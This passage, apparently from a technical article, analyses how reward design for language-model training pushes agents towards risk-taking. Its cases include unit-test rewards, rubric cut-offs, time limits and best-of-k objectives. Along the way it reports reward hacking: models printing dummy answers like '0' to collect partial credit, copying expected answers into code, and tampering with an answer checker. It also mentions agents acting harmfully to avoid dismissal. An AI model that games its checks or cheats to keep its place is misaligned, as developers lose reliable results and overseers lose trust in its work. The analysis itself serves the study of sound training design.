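Jarne Ornia and colleagues then consider a human who can change the reward for each outcome but can't see which action the agent took. Increasing the penalty for a disaster has no effect if the disaster already uses up the agent's whole budget. They prove that a large enough bonus for the outcomes of a safer action will make the agent avoid the disaster, as long as the dangerous action never produces those outcomes. The assistant example meets this condition because asking for more detail always gets a neutral reaction, which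 the other two replies never do. If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, a bonus would not be guaranteed to work, because the moderate and the extremely detailed answers both usually satisfy the person and a bonus for satisfaction would reward both.

The bonus for a neutral reaction can leave the person worse off on average, and the proof does not cover this drawback. With one reply left and a budget of 10, the bonus has to exceed 8 to prevent the reckless answer. The agent then asks for more detail instead of answering, and the person gets 1 on average, compared with 4.5 from the reckless answer. The bonus therefore makes sense only if avoiding the loss of 100 matters more to the person than almost anything else.

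An agent with a budget floor is more like a shareholder than like an agent with a pass mark, because its reward keeps growing with its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' coin game illustrates the difference.

### Three rounds with one dollar

A player has $1 and three rounds. In each round she flips either a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which is equally likely to win or lose her $10. She stops if she runs out of money. The gold coin gains her nothing on average, and three silver flips would take her safely to $4.

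We can find the best plan by working backwards. In the last round, a player with less than $8 should flip gold, because she has an even chance of gaining $10 and can lose only what she has. If she has $1, she ends with $5.50 on average. Suppose she wins a gold flip in the first round and has $11 with two rounds left. If she flips gold again, she has either $21, which becomes $22 in the last round, or $1, which becomes $5.50 on average. Her overall average is then $13.75, compared with $13 for two silver flips. Since she wins the first flip half the time, starting with gold gives her $6.875 on average. If she starts with silver, she has $2, and the best plan from there gives her $6.50 on average.

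| Rounds | Average final budget, silver first | Average final budget, gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.875 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |

With ten rounds, silver flips take her to $11 for certain. If she starts with gold, she is equally likely to finish with $20 or nothing.

With a pass-fail reward and a pass mark of $4, the same player would flip silver three times and be certain to pass. With a mark of $10, she would need a gold flip, which gives her a 50 per cent chance of passing. A player who wants the largest average budget gambles in both cases.

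Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the game to five language models from 2025 and earlier and asked for the first move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three chose gold with three rounds and silver with ten. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason in this way, chose silver both times. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer fast and intuitively, they too chose silver with three rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say the trial is an illustration and isn't meant to be statistically significant.

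The prompt told each model that it was a rational player who wanted to maximise its expected returns, so the trial tested whether the models could work out the best move when asked to. It couldn't show whether they are inclined to gamble on their own. The transcripts show that Gemini 2.5 Pro did the calculation above correctly in the three-round game. In the ten-round game, it counted the full $10 loss against a player who had less than that, and concluded that silver is always better. The same reasoning would have led it to choose silver with three rounds. It got the right answer for ten rounds without weighing the future against limited liability, the trade-off the trial was meant to illustrate.

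The rules were also ambiguous. Gemini 2.0 Flash described a player who loses the first gold flip as having a net worth of −$9. If the player really owes that money, silver is the right choice with three rounds, and the model's caution was not a mistake.

Nobody appears to have repeated the coin game on newer models, or with enough runs to measure how often each one gambles. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tests something closer to a pass mark than to a budget floor. In its games, models that could choose their own stakes went bankrupt more often when the prompt either had them set themselves a goal or told them to maximise their reward. In another experiment, the bankruptcy rate across six models rose from 5.8 to 46.5 per cent as the maximum stake allowed rose from $10 to $70.

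*Survive at All Costs* (2026) put an agent in charge of a company's financial files and told it that it would be dismissed if the losses continued. The paper found that models may behave harmfully under such threats, but cheating to keep a job is different from choosing an option with more variable results. By contrast, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models playing poker took fewer risks as the blinds (the bets players must make before seeing their cards) rose. One model kept entering uncertain hands but became less willing to raise the stakes once it was in.

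## Unit tests as a reward: all tests or a share of tests

Developers usually train coding agents by running unit tests on the finished code and computing a reward from the results. Some give 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, the all-tests reward from the bug example. Others give the share of tests that passed. The choice affects whether an agent that is behind gains from gambling, although developers have mostly debated it for other reasons, such as learning speed and cheating.

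### What the tests check

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an agent on 1,000 repository tasks written by experts at the company Surge AI. Each task consists of a snapshot of a real codebase and a written request for a change. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the codebase. When it stops, a program runs two groups of tests on the resulting code.

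Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the requested change is made correctly. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and should still pass afterwards, so they detect when an agent breaks existing features. The agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests, because it could otherwise write code that handles only the tested cases. Many pass-to-pass tests come from the codebase's own test suite, though in about half the tasks the expert added hidden ones.

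Combining the two groups into a single pass rate would give odd results. Suppose a task has 12 fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that does nothing passes 100 of the 112 and earns 0.89. An agent that adds the whole feature but fails ten of the old tests earns only 0.91. Developers who want to give partial credit therefore have to decide separately how to score the old tests.

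### What recent training runs rewarded

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes solutions to programming contest problems. *Open, Compact Code Generator* reports that the model earned a reward only when its program passed all 15 of a problem's hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. The developers called this a "sparse outcome reward", according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that the developers chose this strict rule because it stops the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling a few easy cases without solving the problem.

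Some of the same people then trained an agent to repair real codebases. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the agent's patch passes a sample of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and "no reward if the LLM's code fails on at least one test case". Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* gives 1 for passing every test and −1 for a single wrong answer or for exceeding the time or memory limit. Each problem has hundreds of tests on average. Using −1 instead of 0 for failure does not change the ranking of methods.

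Other developers give partial credit. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), a model writes a program, receives one public test that the program failed, and tries again. Its reward is the share of hidden tests passed. Li and colleagues list several more examples. Xiaomi's MiMo gives difficult tests more weight, PRIME uses the unweighted share of tests passed, and DELTA starts with that share and later rewards only programs that pass every test.

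Mehta and colleagues combined the two ideas in their training of Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the company Moonshot AI. If $N_F$ is the number of fail-to-pass tests, and $k$ the number of them that pass, the reward is

$$R = \frac{k}{N_F} \text{ if every pass-to-pass test passes}, \qquad R = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

An agent that passes 3 of 12 new tests earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and fails one of 100 old tests earns 0. The developers wanted "no exchange rate between new and existing behavior", so that the agent couldn't trade an old feature for a new one.

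### Ten tests, a patch and a rewrite

Suppose a task has ten hidden tests. A careful patch always passes six of them. A rewrite passes all ten 20 per cent of the time and none otherwise. On average, the patch passes six tests and the rewrite passes two.

| Reward | Patch earns | Rewrite earns |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pass rate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Half of each | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Three quarters all tests, one quarter pass rate | 0.15 | 0.2 |

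The pass rate rises linearly with the number of tests passed, so it meets the concavity test on that scale, and the agent picks the method that passes more tests on average. The all-tests reward stays the same from zero to nine passed tests and jumps at the tenth, so the agent picks the rewrite.

A developer can mix the two, with a weight of $w$ on the all-tests bonus and $1-w$ on the pass rate. The patch then earns $0.6(1-w)$. The rewrite earns 0.2 whatever the weight, because its pass rate and its chance of the bonus both average 0.2. The agent prefers the patch when

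$$0.6(1-w) > 0.2, \qquad \text{that is, when } w < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

In an all-or-nothing gamble like this, an agent whose safe method falls short of a perfect run will give up as much as a fraction $w$ of its average number of passed tests for a chance at the bonus. With $w$ at two thirds, it would accept a drop from 6 tests to 2, which is the rewrite's average, but with $w$ at a tenth it would accept a drop only to 5.4. A developer can therefore keep some emphasis on finished work by giving a small bonus for a perfect run, which encourages only a little gambling.

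Even when the reward is the pure pass rate, the rewrite is sometimes the right choice. If the patch could pass only one test, the rewrite would pass more on average.

The reward for Kimi K2.7 Code falls between the two, because it is the share of new tests satisfied but drops to 0 if an old test breaks. Suppose an agent has satisfied 10 of 12 new tests without breaking anything, so stopping now would earn 0.83. A bolder change would satisfy all 12 but might break an old feature. The change raises the agent's expected reward only if the chance of damage is below one in six. With an all-tests reward, the agent would earn nothing by stopping, so the change would raise its expected reward unless damage was certain. Under the Kimi reward, an agent that has satisfied only 3 of the 12 tests would gain from such a change at any chance of damage below 75 per cent. Once an agent has broken an old test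 that it can't repair, it earns 0 whatever it does next, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

Results from failed coding attempts suggest that partial credit gives agents a lot to lose. Before training Kimi K2.7 Code further, Mehta and colleagues tested it on 113 requests for new features from DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. The model completed 30 of them. The median failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the fail-to-pass tests, and 84 per cent of failed attempts broke no old tests. The all-tests reward gives every failed attempt zero. Under the gated pass rate, an agent that had passed 86 per cent of the fail-to-pass tests and broken nothing could stop and earn 0.86, so it would turn down any all-or-nothing rewrite with less than an 86 per cent chance of complete success.

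### Tests that fail together

A pass rate rises smoothly only if the tests can fail separately. Suppose eight of the ten tests need the same file parser (the code that reads input files) to work completely. If the agent works carefully, it gets most of the parser working, passes only the other two tests, and earns 0.2. If it attempts a rewrite, it has a 30 per cent chance of passing all ten tests, and otherwise it breaks the program and passes none. The rewrite earns 0.3 on average, so the agent gambles even though its reward is a pass rate.

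The concavity test has to use code quality, because a reward that is linear in the number of tests passed can still be a step function of quality. This happens whenever many tests depend on one piece of code, even if nobody designed the reward that way. If that code is a parser, the pass rate works much like a pass-fail reward for finishing the parser.

Li and colleagues measured how often this kind of bunching happens. They took groups of 16 programs that a model had written for the same contest problem and left out groups in which every program scored the same. Of the remaining programs, 47.2 per cent had a pass rate between 0 and 1, so slightly more than half still passed everything or nothing. In many of the groups they left out, all 16 programs probably passed every test or all 16 failed every test, so including those groups would make the bunching stronger. Still, the pass rates were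 far from equivalent to a pass-fail reward. I expect more bunching in a large codebase, where a typing error in one shared file can fail every test that loads it.

A pass rate also measures only what the tests check. An agent that passes all ten tests earns 1 even if its code is slow or insecure, and it loses nothing by deleting a file that no test reads. For damage that the tests catch, the pass rate works better than the all-tests reward, because an agent that could have earned 0.6 now loses 0.6 by breaking the program. That loss is still far smaller than the penalties of 25 or more that were needed to protect a user's data from an agent that was far behind.

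### The case against all-or-nothing scoring

The usual argument against the all-tests reward has nothing to do with gambling. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the task teaches the model nothing. Mehta and colleagues work out how often that happens. If each attempt passes with probability $q$ and the group has $G$ attempts, the chance of a wasted group is

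$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

Under a pass-fail reward, a group of eight attempts is wasted if they all fail. This happens to 43 per cent of groups when the model passes a tenth of the time, and to 66 per cent when it passes a twentieth. The share of tests passed still separates better failures from worse ones. Partial credit was probably useful in this case, and the trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested, including a rise from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent on DeepSWE. But there was only one training run, so nobody can tell how much of that gain came from partial credit and how much from the tasks.

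Together AI ran into the same difficulty with an all-tests reward. The reward worked on one collection of software tasks, R2E-Gym, but on two others the agent improved little, and often none of its attempts at a task succeeded. The developers attribute the difference to R2E-Gym's better progression from easier to harder tasks.

With 32 attempts per task instead of eight, the share of groups in which every attempt fails drops from 66 to 19 per cent at a pass rate of one in twenty, though each task takes four times as much computing. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, used groups of 32 to train small models in less common programming languages. Their starting model, Qwen 3 4B, passed all the tests on the Fortran training problems in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, or about one in 1,100. An all-tests reward was still enough to train it. Rewards stayed at zero for the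 first several steps and then rose, and over one pass through the 5,369 problems, 6.64 per cent of the model's attempts succeeded. So sparse rewards are a real problem but easy to overstate, at least when some problems are easy enough to solve by luck.

An all-tests reward can also reinforce bad habits. Together AI noted that an agent may "stumble upon correct patches and pass all tests without knowing". For example, it may fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit random files until it runs out of time. Rewarding that attempt makes the random edits more likely too. The developers therefore excluded attempts that hit a time or length limit, so the agent earned a reward only when it decided to submit its work.

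A model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. NousCoder's starting model solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 training problems on every attempt, and Nous Research suggests filtering these out before training. That would leave the problems the model sometimes fails, where choosing a careful or a bold method can change the reward.

### The case against partial credit

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried partial credit, with bad results. They trained Qwen 3 4B to write Lua, giving a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and, as encouragement, 0.2 for one that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The average reward from partial credit soon rose faster than the reward from correct programs. Many of the programs did not attempt the problem and just printed a fixed answer such as "0", which the model described as a "draft".

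A little algebra shows why. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and crashes or runs out of time with probability $c$. Otherwise it runs and gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is $p + 0.2(1-p-c)$, while a dummy program earns 0.2 every time. The dummy program is the better choice when

$$p < \frac{c}{4}.$$

If 60 per cent of honest attempts crash, the model earns more on average by giving up on any problem it solves less than 15 per cent of the time. An agent that is behind then avoids the gamble and takes a sure 0.2 over an uncertain 1, because the developer gives partial credit for a result that the agent can reach without doing the work.

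The models trained with partial credit solved 13.3 and 15.6 per cent of the held-out problems in two runs, compared with 24.8 per cent for the model trained on the all-tests reward. On a second benchmark, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, they scored 18.6 and 20.2 per cent against 23.0. Part of that smaller gap may be due to chance, since two other runs with the all-tests reward and the same main settings scored 19.9 and 21.6. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs for passing the public tests alone, and the models tended to copy the expected answers into the code.

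Sijwali and Saha (2026) were more generous in *SecureCodeRL*. Their score for working code gives 0.2 to a program that is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. They sensibly rewarded output because about a quarter of the failures they examined printed nothing, and some of those programs had computed a result but left out the line that prints it. But the total reward is 60 per cent this score and 40 per cent a security check, so a program that only prints "0" would earn $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76$, and solving the problem would add only 0.24.

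We can't tell from their results whether a model would exploit this. The pilot tested each version of a small model on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 60 per cent of them, up from 45 per cent before reinforcement learning. It passed at least one test on one problem, while the starting model passed no tests. Two other versions wrote valid code less often than the starting model. Sijwali and Saha did not train a version on an all-tests reward, but they acknowledge this gap and plan to fill it.

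A reward for code that merely runs is especially easy to exploit, and a reward for the share of hidden tests passed is only somewhat harder to exploit. If a problem asks for "yes" or "no" and half the tests expect "no", a program that always prints "no" earns 0.5. The strongest argument for the all-tests reward is that it gives this program 0.

A model can still cheat a pass-fail reward. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment called Countdown-Code, in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. The checker gives a pass or a fail, and a separate calculation shows whether the answer is correct, so the researchers can count how often a model passes without solving the puzzle. Tampering is a gamble that is very likely to succeed, so partial credit makes no difference to a model that can do it. Bad tests do damage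 under either reward. Luo and colleagues found that several popular problem collections had flawed or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards and destabilised training. They kept only the problems whose official solutions passed every test.

An all-tests reward can also encourage an agent to be careful. Together AI says its agent, trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, learned to think through unusual inputs and to run a codebase's existing tests before submitting. The evidence is a handful of examples, but it fits the theory, because an agent that is ahead can best protect a likely pass by checking its work.

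### Comparing the two rewards directly

In the most careful comparison, Li and colleagues trained three small language models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,521 contest problems. They trained each model once with the all-tests reward and once with the pass rate, keeping everything else the same, including the 768 training steps and 16 attempts per problem. For one model, they repeated the comparison with a second algorithm, RLOO, which also scores each attempt relative to the others in its group but doesn't rescale the differences. They tested the models on 403 new problems, measuring the chance that a single attempt passes every test and the chance that at least one of sixteen does.

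| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-tests reward | One attempt, pass rate | Sixteen attempts, all-tests reward | Sixteen attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

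In the main run (the first row), the model learned faster at first with the pass rate as its reward, but the advantage shrank during training. The pass rate ended 0.3 points ahead on single attempts and 2 points behind on sixteen. The other rows show no gain on single attempts. The loss on sixteen attempts is about eight problems out of 403, which would mean little in one row, but it appears in all four. For 97 per cent of the training problems, either both versions of the first model could solve the problem or neither could.

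Li and colleagues tested why the additional information didn't help. They took 392 problems on which none of the 16 attempts had passed every test. Under the all-tests reward, the model learns nothing from such a group of attempts. One small training step based on the pass rates barely raised the probability of a known correct program. The same kind of step had a clear effect when they put a correct program into the group.

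The pass rate often ranked failed programs wrongly. In one problem, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84 per cent of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time. A program with a sounder method and a small logical error scored lower. Another model classified each failed program as fixable or on the wrong track. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 116 of those the best wrong-track program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 57 per cent of all the groups, the training step pushed the model towards some wrong-track program and away from some fixable one.

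This complicates the ten-test example, which assumed that six passed tests are worth more than none. They often are, especially in repairing existing software, where one remaining fault is much better than a broken program. But for a contest problem, a program that passes six tests may be impossible to repair. Developers who want to discourage gambling should probably use a pass rate for software repair but be wary of using one for contest problems.

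None of these studies measured risk-taking. They scored models by the number of problems solved, which rises when a gamble succeeds. In the ten-test example, a model that switches from the patch to the rewrite goes from solving 0 per cent of such tasks to solving 20 per cent, while the average number of tests it passes drops from six to two. That would count as progress on these benchmarks. To detect gambling, researchers would have to look at the failures and check whether a model trained on the all-tests reward writes more programs that pass no tests, especially on problems it rarely solves. Li and colleagues trained the same model both ways, which is the right design for that check.

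The all-tests models' lead on sixteen attempts is at most weak evidence that they took more risks. Because both groups scored equally on single attempts, the lead means that the all-tests models solved more problems at least once but solved each one less often, as we would expect from models that take more chances. The lead could just as well have arisen because rewarding the share of tests passed taught the other models to settle on programs that took the wrong approach but passed most of the tests. Li and colleagues have direct evidence that models settle on such programs under this reward.

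They also tried two compromises on the first model. Giving more weight to difficult tests produced 40.4 per cent on single attempts and 55.3 per cent on sixteen. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the all-tests reward for the remaining 512 produced 40.6 and 57.8 per cent, about the same as using the all-tests reward throughout. The second compromise makes early learning easier but would do little to discourage gambling, because for the last two thirds of training the agent earns nothing for the patch that passes six tests and an average of 0.2 for the rewrite.

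## Other training rewards: time limits, wins, cut-offs and best of several tries

Unit tests can grade only work that runs, so developers use other rules for research reports, conversations and long projects. Whether a rule encourages gambling still depends on the shape of the curve from quality to reward. Comparing the careful method (mean 60, spread 5) with the bold one (mean 55, spread 15) is enough to try out most of these rules.

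### Beating one rival or seven

In one scoring method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model acting as judge compares an answer with a high-quality reference and decides only which is better. If the reference has quality $q$, the reward is

$$R = 1 \text{ if } Q > q, \qquad R = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

so the reference is a pass mark. Against a reference of quality 70, the bold method again wins about seven times as often as the careful one. The better the reference, the more attempts start out behind.

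*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a gentler version. The judge compares every pair of attempts at the same task, and an attempt with $w$ wins in a group of $G$ earns $w/(G-1)$, the share of its comparisons it won. In a group of eight careful attempts, each wins half its comparisons on average. An attempt that switched to the bold method would win 38 per cent on average, so switching would lower its expected reward. The agent isn't behind in this case, because its rivals are no better than it is.

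If the judge rewarded only the best of the eight attempts, and all eight were careful, each would win 12.5 per cent of the time. A lone bold attempt among seven careful ones would win 22 per cent of the time, while a lone careful attempt among seven bold ones would win only 7 per cent. Training would therefore push all eight towards the bold method, even though it averages five points less. Each attempt has to beat the best of seven rivals, which averages about 67 when they are careful, so nearly every attempt is likely to fall short.

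### Cut-offs on a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging work that no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, likewise describe adding up points for satisfied criteria as a common approach. Like the share of tests passed, the plain sum favours the method with the higher average. Under a cut-off of eight criteria out of ten, a cautious report that always meets seven earns 0, while an ambitious one that meets all ten 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise three, earns 0.30.

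Lowering the cut-off to seven would fix this example but create the same problem for a report that meets six. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that a policy trained on one cut-off can do well at that level but still do poorly at higher ones.

The cut-off can also apply to each criterion separately. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about criteria that a report "partially satisfied". The paper reduced the three verdicts to two, on the principle of "no reward unless fully satisfied", and then combined the criteria by weight. Suppose a cautious paragraph always partially satisfies a criterion, while a bold claim fully satisfies it 45 per cent of the time and otherwise does not satisfy it at all. With half credit for partial success, the cautious paragraph averages 0.50 and the bold claim 0.45. Under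 the strict rule, they average 0 and 0.45. A report that makes such bold claims on ten independent criteria satisfies 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1.6, so its total score would look fairly steady to a reviewer.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes another common rule, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *TIAR* (2026) works through the case $\lambda = 1$, where this threshold is one half. In *TruthRL* (2025), a pass-fail reward soon drove declining to nearly zero, while this three-valued reward preserved it.

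### A soft pass mark

Many language models train on scores from a reward model, which is a learned judge of human taste. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score $r$ through an S-shaped curve centred on the score of a reference answer:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. The curve bends upward below the reference and downward above it, so it works like a smoothed pass-fail reward.

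An answer that always scores 3 below the reference earns 0.047. A gamble with the same average, which scores either level with the reference or 6 below it, earns 0.25. When an answer always scores 3 above the reference, switching to a gamble between scoring level and scoring 6 above cuts the reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward, the share of the starting model's answers that the new answer beats. If those answers' scores follow a bell curve, the reward is also an S-shaped function of the new answer's score, the same curve that an agent faces when it knows only the distribution of a pass mark.

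The incentive to take risks is probably mild. Fu and colleagues start training from the same model that supplies the reference answers, so a typical answer begins near the middle of the curve, where the curve is almost straight. As the model improves, its answers move into the part where more variation in quality lowers the average reward. The exceptions are prompts on which the model's usual answer is much worse than its reference. There would be many more of these if a developer took the references from a stronger model.

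### Step and time limits

Developers also choose the step limits that can put an agent behind. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allowed its coding agents 250 steps and two hours per task, and counted overruns as failures. In training, *SWE-Master* (2026) allowed 150 turns and 90 minutes. Its reward starts from the all-tests reward $r$:

$$R = r \text{ if the agent submits its work}, \qquad R = 0.5\,r \text{ if it runs out of turns, time or text.}$$

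Suppose a careful repair takes 40 turns and works 90 per cent of the time, while a rewrite takes 10 turns and works 30 per cent of the time. With 100 turns left, the agent should repair. With 20 left, it can't finish the repair, so it should rewrite. The half reward for overruns doesn't change this, because an unfinished repair would earn zero anyway.

The half reward also solved a problem with runs that hit a limit. Early in training, about 20 per cent of runs did so, often because the agent kept writing and revising its own tests without submitting anything. Those runs earned nothing, and training eventually collapsed. But 24.3 per cent of them contained a working fix, so the developers began to grade the code as it stood when the run was cut off. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) instead gives −1 to any run that exceeds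 its turn limit without an answer, so on its last turn the agent should submit something, however poor.

The developers of SWE-Master also tell the agent after every turn how many turns remain. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that without the remaining time, an agent can't distinguish two situations that differ only in the time left. An agent that has this information can plan sensibly, but it can also learn to be careful until the last few turns and then gamble.

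A longer time limit puts fewer agents behind, up to a point. When the developers raised the limit from 25 to 150 turns, the share of bugs that the trained model fixed rose to 61.4 per cent, but the gains levelled off after about 125 turns. Most of the remaining failures therefore probably came from lack of ability rather than too few turns.

### Keeping the best of several tries

Developers often let a model try a task several times and keep the best result. Some also train on that result, as in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025). For graded scores, the reward for $k$ tries is

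$$R = \max(Q_1, \dots, Q_k).$$

If the best of the other tries scored $M$, one more try with score $Q$ raises the best score by $\max(Q - M, 0)$. This is the payoff of a call option with a strike price of $M$, so more spread in the scores helps whether the tries are good or bad on average. The table shows the average best score.

| Tries | Careful method | Bold method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
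| 2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| 8 | 67.1 | 76.4 |

If an easier task raised both methods by 20 points, every gap would stay the same. The agent would not prefer caution from any position.

Matrenok and colleagues prove a version of this for training with a penalty on moving too far from the starting model. Maximising the best of $k$ scores then leads to the same policy as ordinary training on the transformed score

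$$S(r) = k \int_{-\infty}^{r} F(u)^{k-1}\,du,$$

where $F(u)$ is the share of the final policy's answers that score $u$ or less. The slope of this curve is $kF(r)^{k-1}$. Since $F$ can only rise with the score, the curve never bends downward.

When only the best of several tries counts, an agent that remembers its earlier tries can do better by gambling after a success and playing safe after a failure. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) compares a safe action that almost always earns ½ with a risky one that earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose the safe action fails 10 per cent of the time and the agent has two tries. Planning in advance to use one of each earns 0.588 on average. Playing safe first, then gambling only if the first try succeeded, earns 0.608. This is the reverse of the football team that attacks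 when it is losing, because a failed second try can't take away the first result.

That protection holds only if the tries run on separate copies. Eight tries on a user's real files are eight chances to delete them.

With a pass-fail reward and independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single try passes. This rises with $p$, so the method that is best for one try is best for any number. With the pass mark at 70 and eight tries, the bold method succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the careful one 17 per cent. When both are ahead, the careful method is still the better choice.

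The number of tries changes which tasks a model learns from. Matrenok and colleagues show that, with the same penalty, training on the best of $k$ tries is equivalent to multiplying the pass-fail reward on each task by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the final policy's chance of passing. With four tries, the multiplier is 3.4 for a task the final policy passes 5 per cent of the time and 0.004 for one it passes 90 per cent of the time.

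### MaxRL, Tail-Likelihood RL and ReMax

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), or MaxRL, maximises the logarithm of the success rate $p$, averaged over tasks. The logarithm rises with $p$, so on any single task the best method is again the one most likely to pass. But a small improvement in $p$ counts in proportion to $1/p$, so it counts 50 times as much on a task with a 2 per cent success rate as on one that the model always solves. Ordinary training averages the learning signal over all attempts, while MaxRL averages it over only the successful ones. If one attempt in sixteen passes, MaxRL therefore gives it sixteen times as much weight.

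This matters for gambling when a model has to use one method on tasks that it can't tell apart. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. On the hard tasks, the careful method passes 2.3 per cent of the time and the bold one 15.9 per cent. On the easy tasks, the rates are 97.7 and 63.1 per cent. The careful method passes 50 per cent of all tasks and the bold one 39.5 per cent, so ordinary training favours the careful method. MaxRL in effect compares geometric means, which are 15 per cent for the careful method and 32 per cent for the bold one, so it favours the bold one. Under either objective, a model that could recognise the hard tasks would use the bold method on those and the careful method on the easy ones.

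In seven of eight comparisons on mathematics problems, models trained with MaxRL solved more problems over many attempts than both their starting models and models trained with GRPO.

Tail-Likelihood RL (September 2026) extends the idea to graded rewards. Let $p(\tau)$ be the chance that the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a level $\tau$. Ordinary training maximises the average of $p(\tau)$ over all levels, which equals the average reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues instead maximise

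$$J = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

They show that this is a weighted combination of the best-of-$k$ objectives for all $k$, so with graded rewards it favours a wider spread of outcomes at every reward level. With pass-fail rewards it is identical to MaxRL.

Take the two actions from before, and let the safe one earn ½ every time. A policy that always plays safe never exceeds ½, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the policy takes the risky action with probability $x$, the objective is

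$$J = \tfrac12 \log\left(1 - \tfrac34 x\right) + \tfrac12 \log \tfrac{x}{4},$$

which is highest at $x = \tfrac23$. The best policy therefore gambles two thirds of the time, although this lowers its average reward from 0.5 to 0.33.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also tested the method on making C++ programs faster. The reward for a rewritten program was its speed-up if it was correct and 0 otherwise, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. At the start, 74.4 per cent of the model's rewrites were wrong and only 2.1 per cent were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, and ended with a mean reward just below 1. The Tail-Likelihood model kept making "risky rewrites" and got more programs wrong, but reached a mean of 2.92. Rewriting was therefore the better choice even if only average reward mattered. This makes the experiment good evidence that the method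 helps a model find rare successes, but little evidence of how much average reward the method will sacrifice when gambling lowers it.

ReMax (June 2026) rewards the best of $M$ tries when the agent doesn't know what its actions are worth. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, maximise

$$E_{\mu}\left[E\left[\max(\mu_{A_1}, \dots, \mu_{A_M})\right]\right],$$

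where $\mu_a$ is the unknown value of action $a$, the outer average runs over the agent's beliefs about those values, and the agent draws the actions $A_1$ to $A_M$ from its policy. In their example, one of two slot machines always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the agent believes with 75 per cent confidence that the paying machine is the second. With one try it should always choose the second. With two tries it does best to choose the second only 75 per cent of the time on each, which finds the paying machine 81 per cent of the time.

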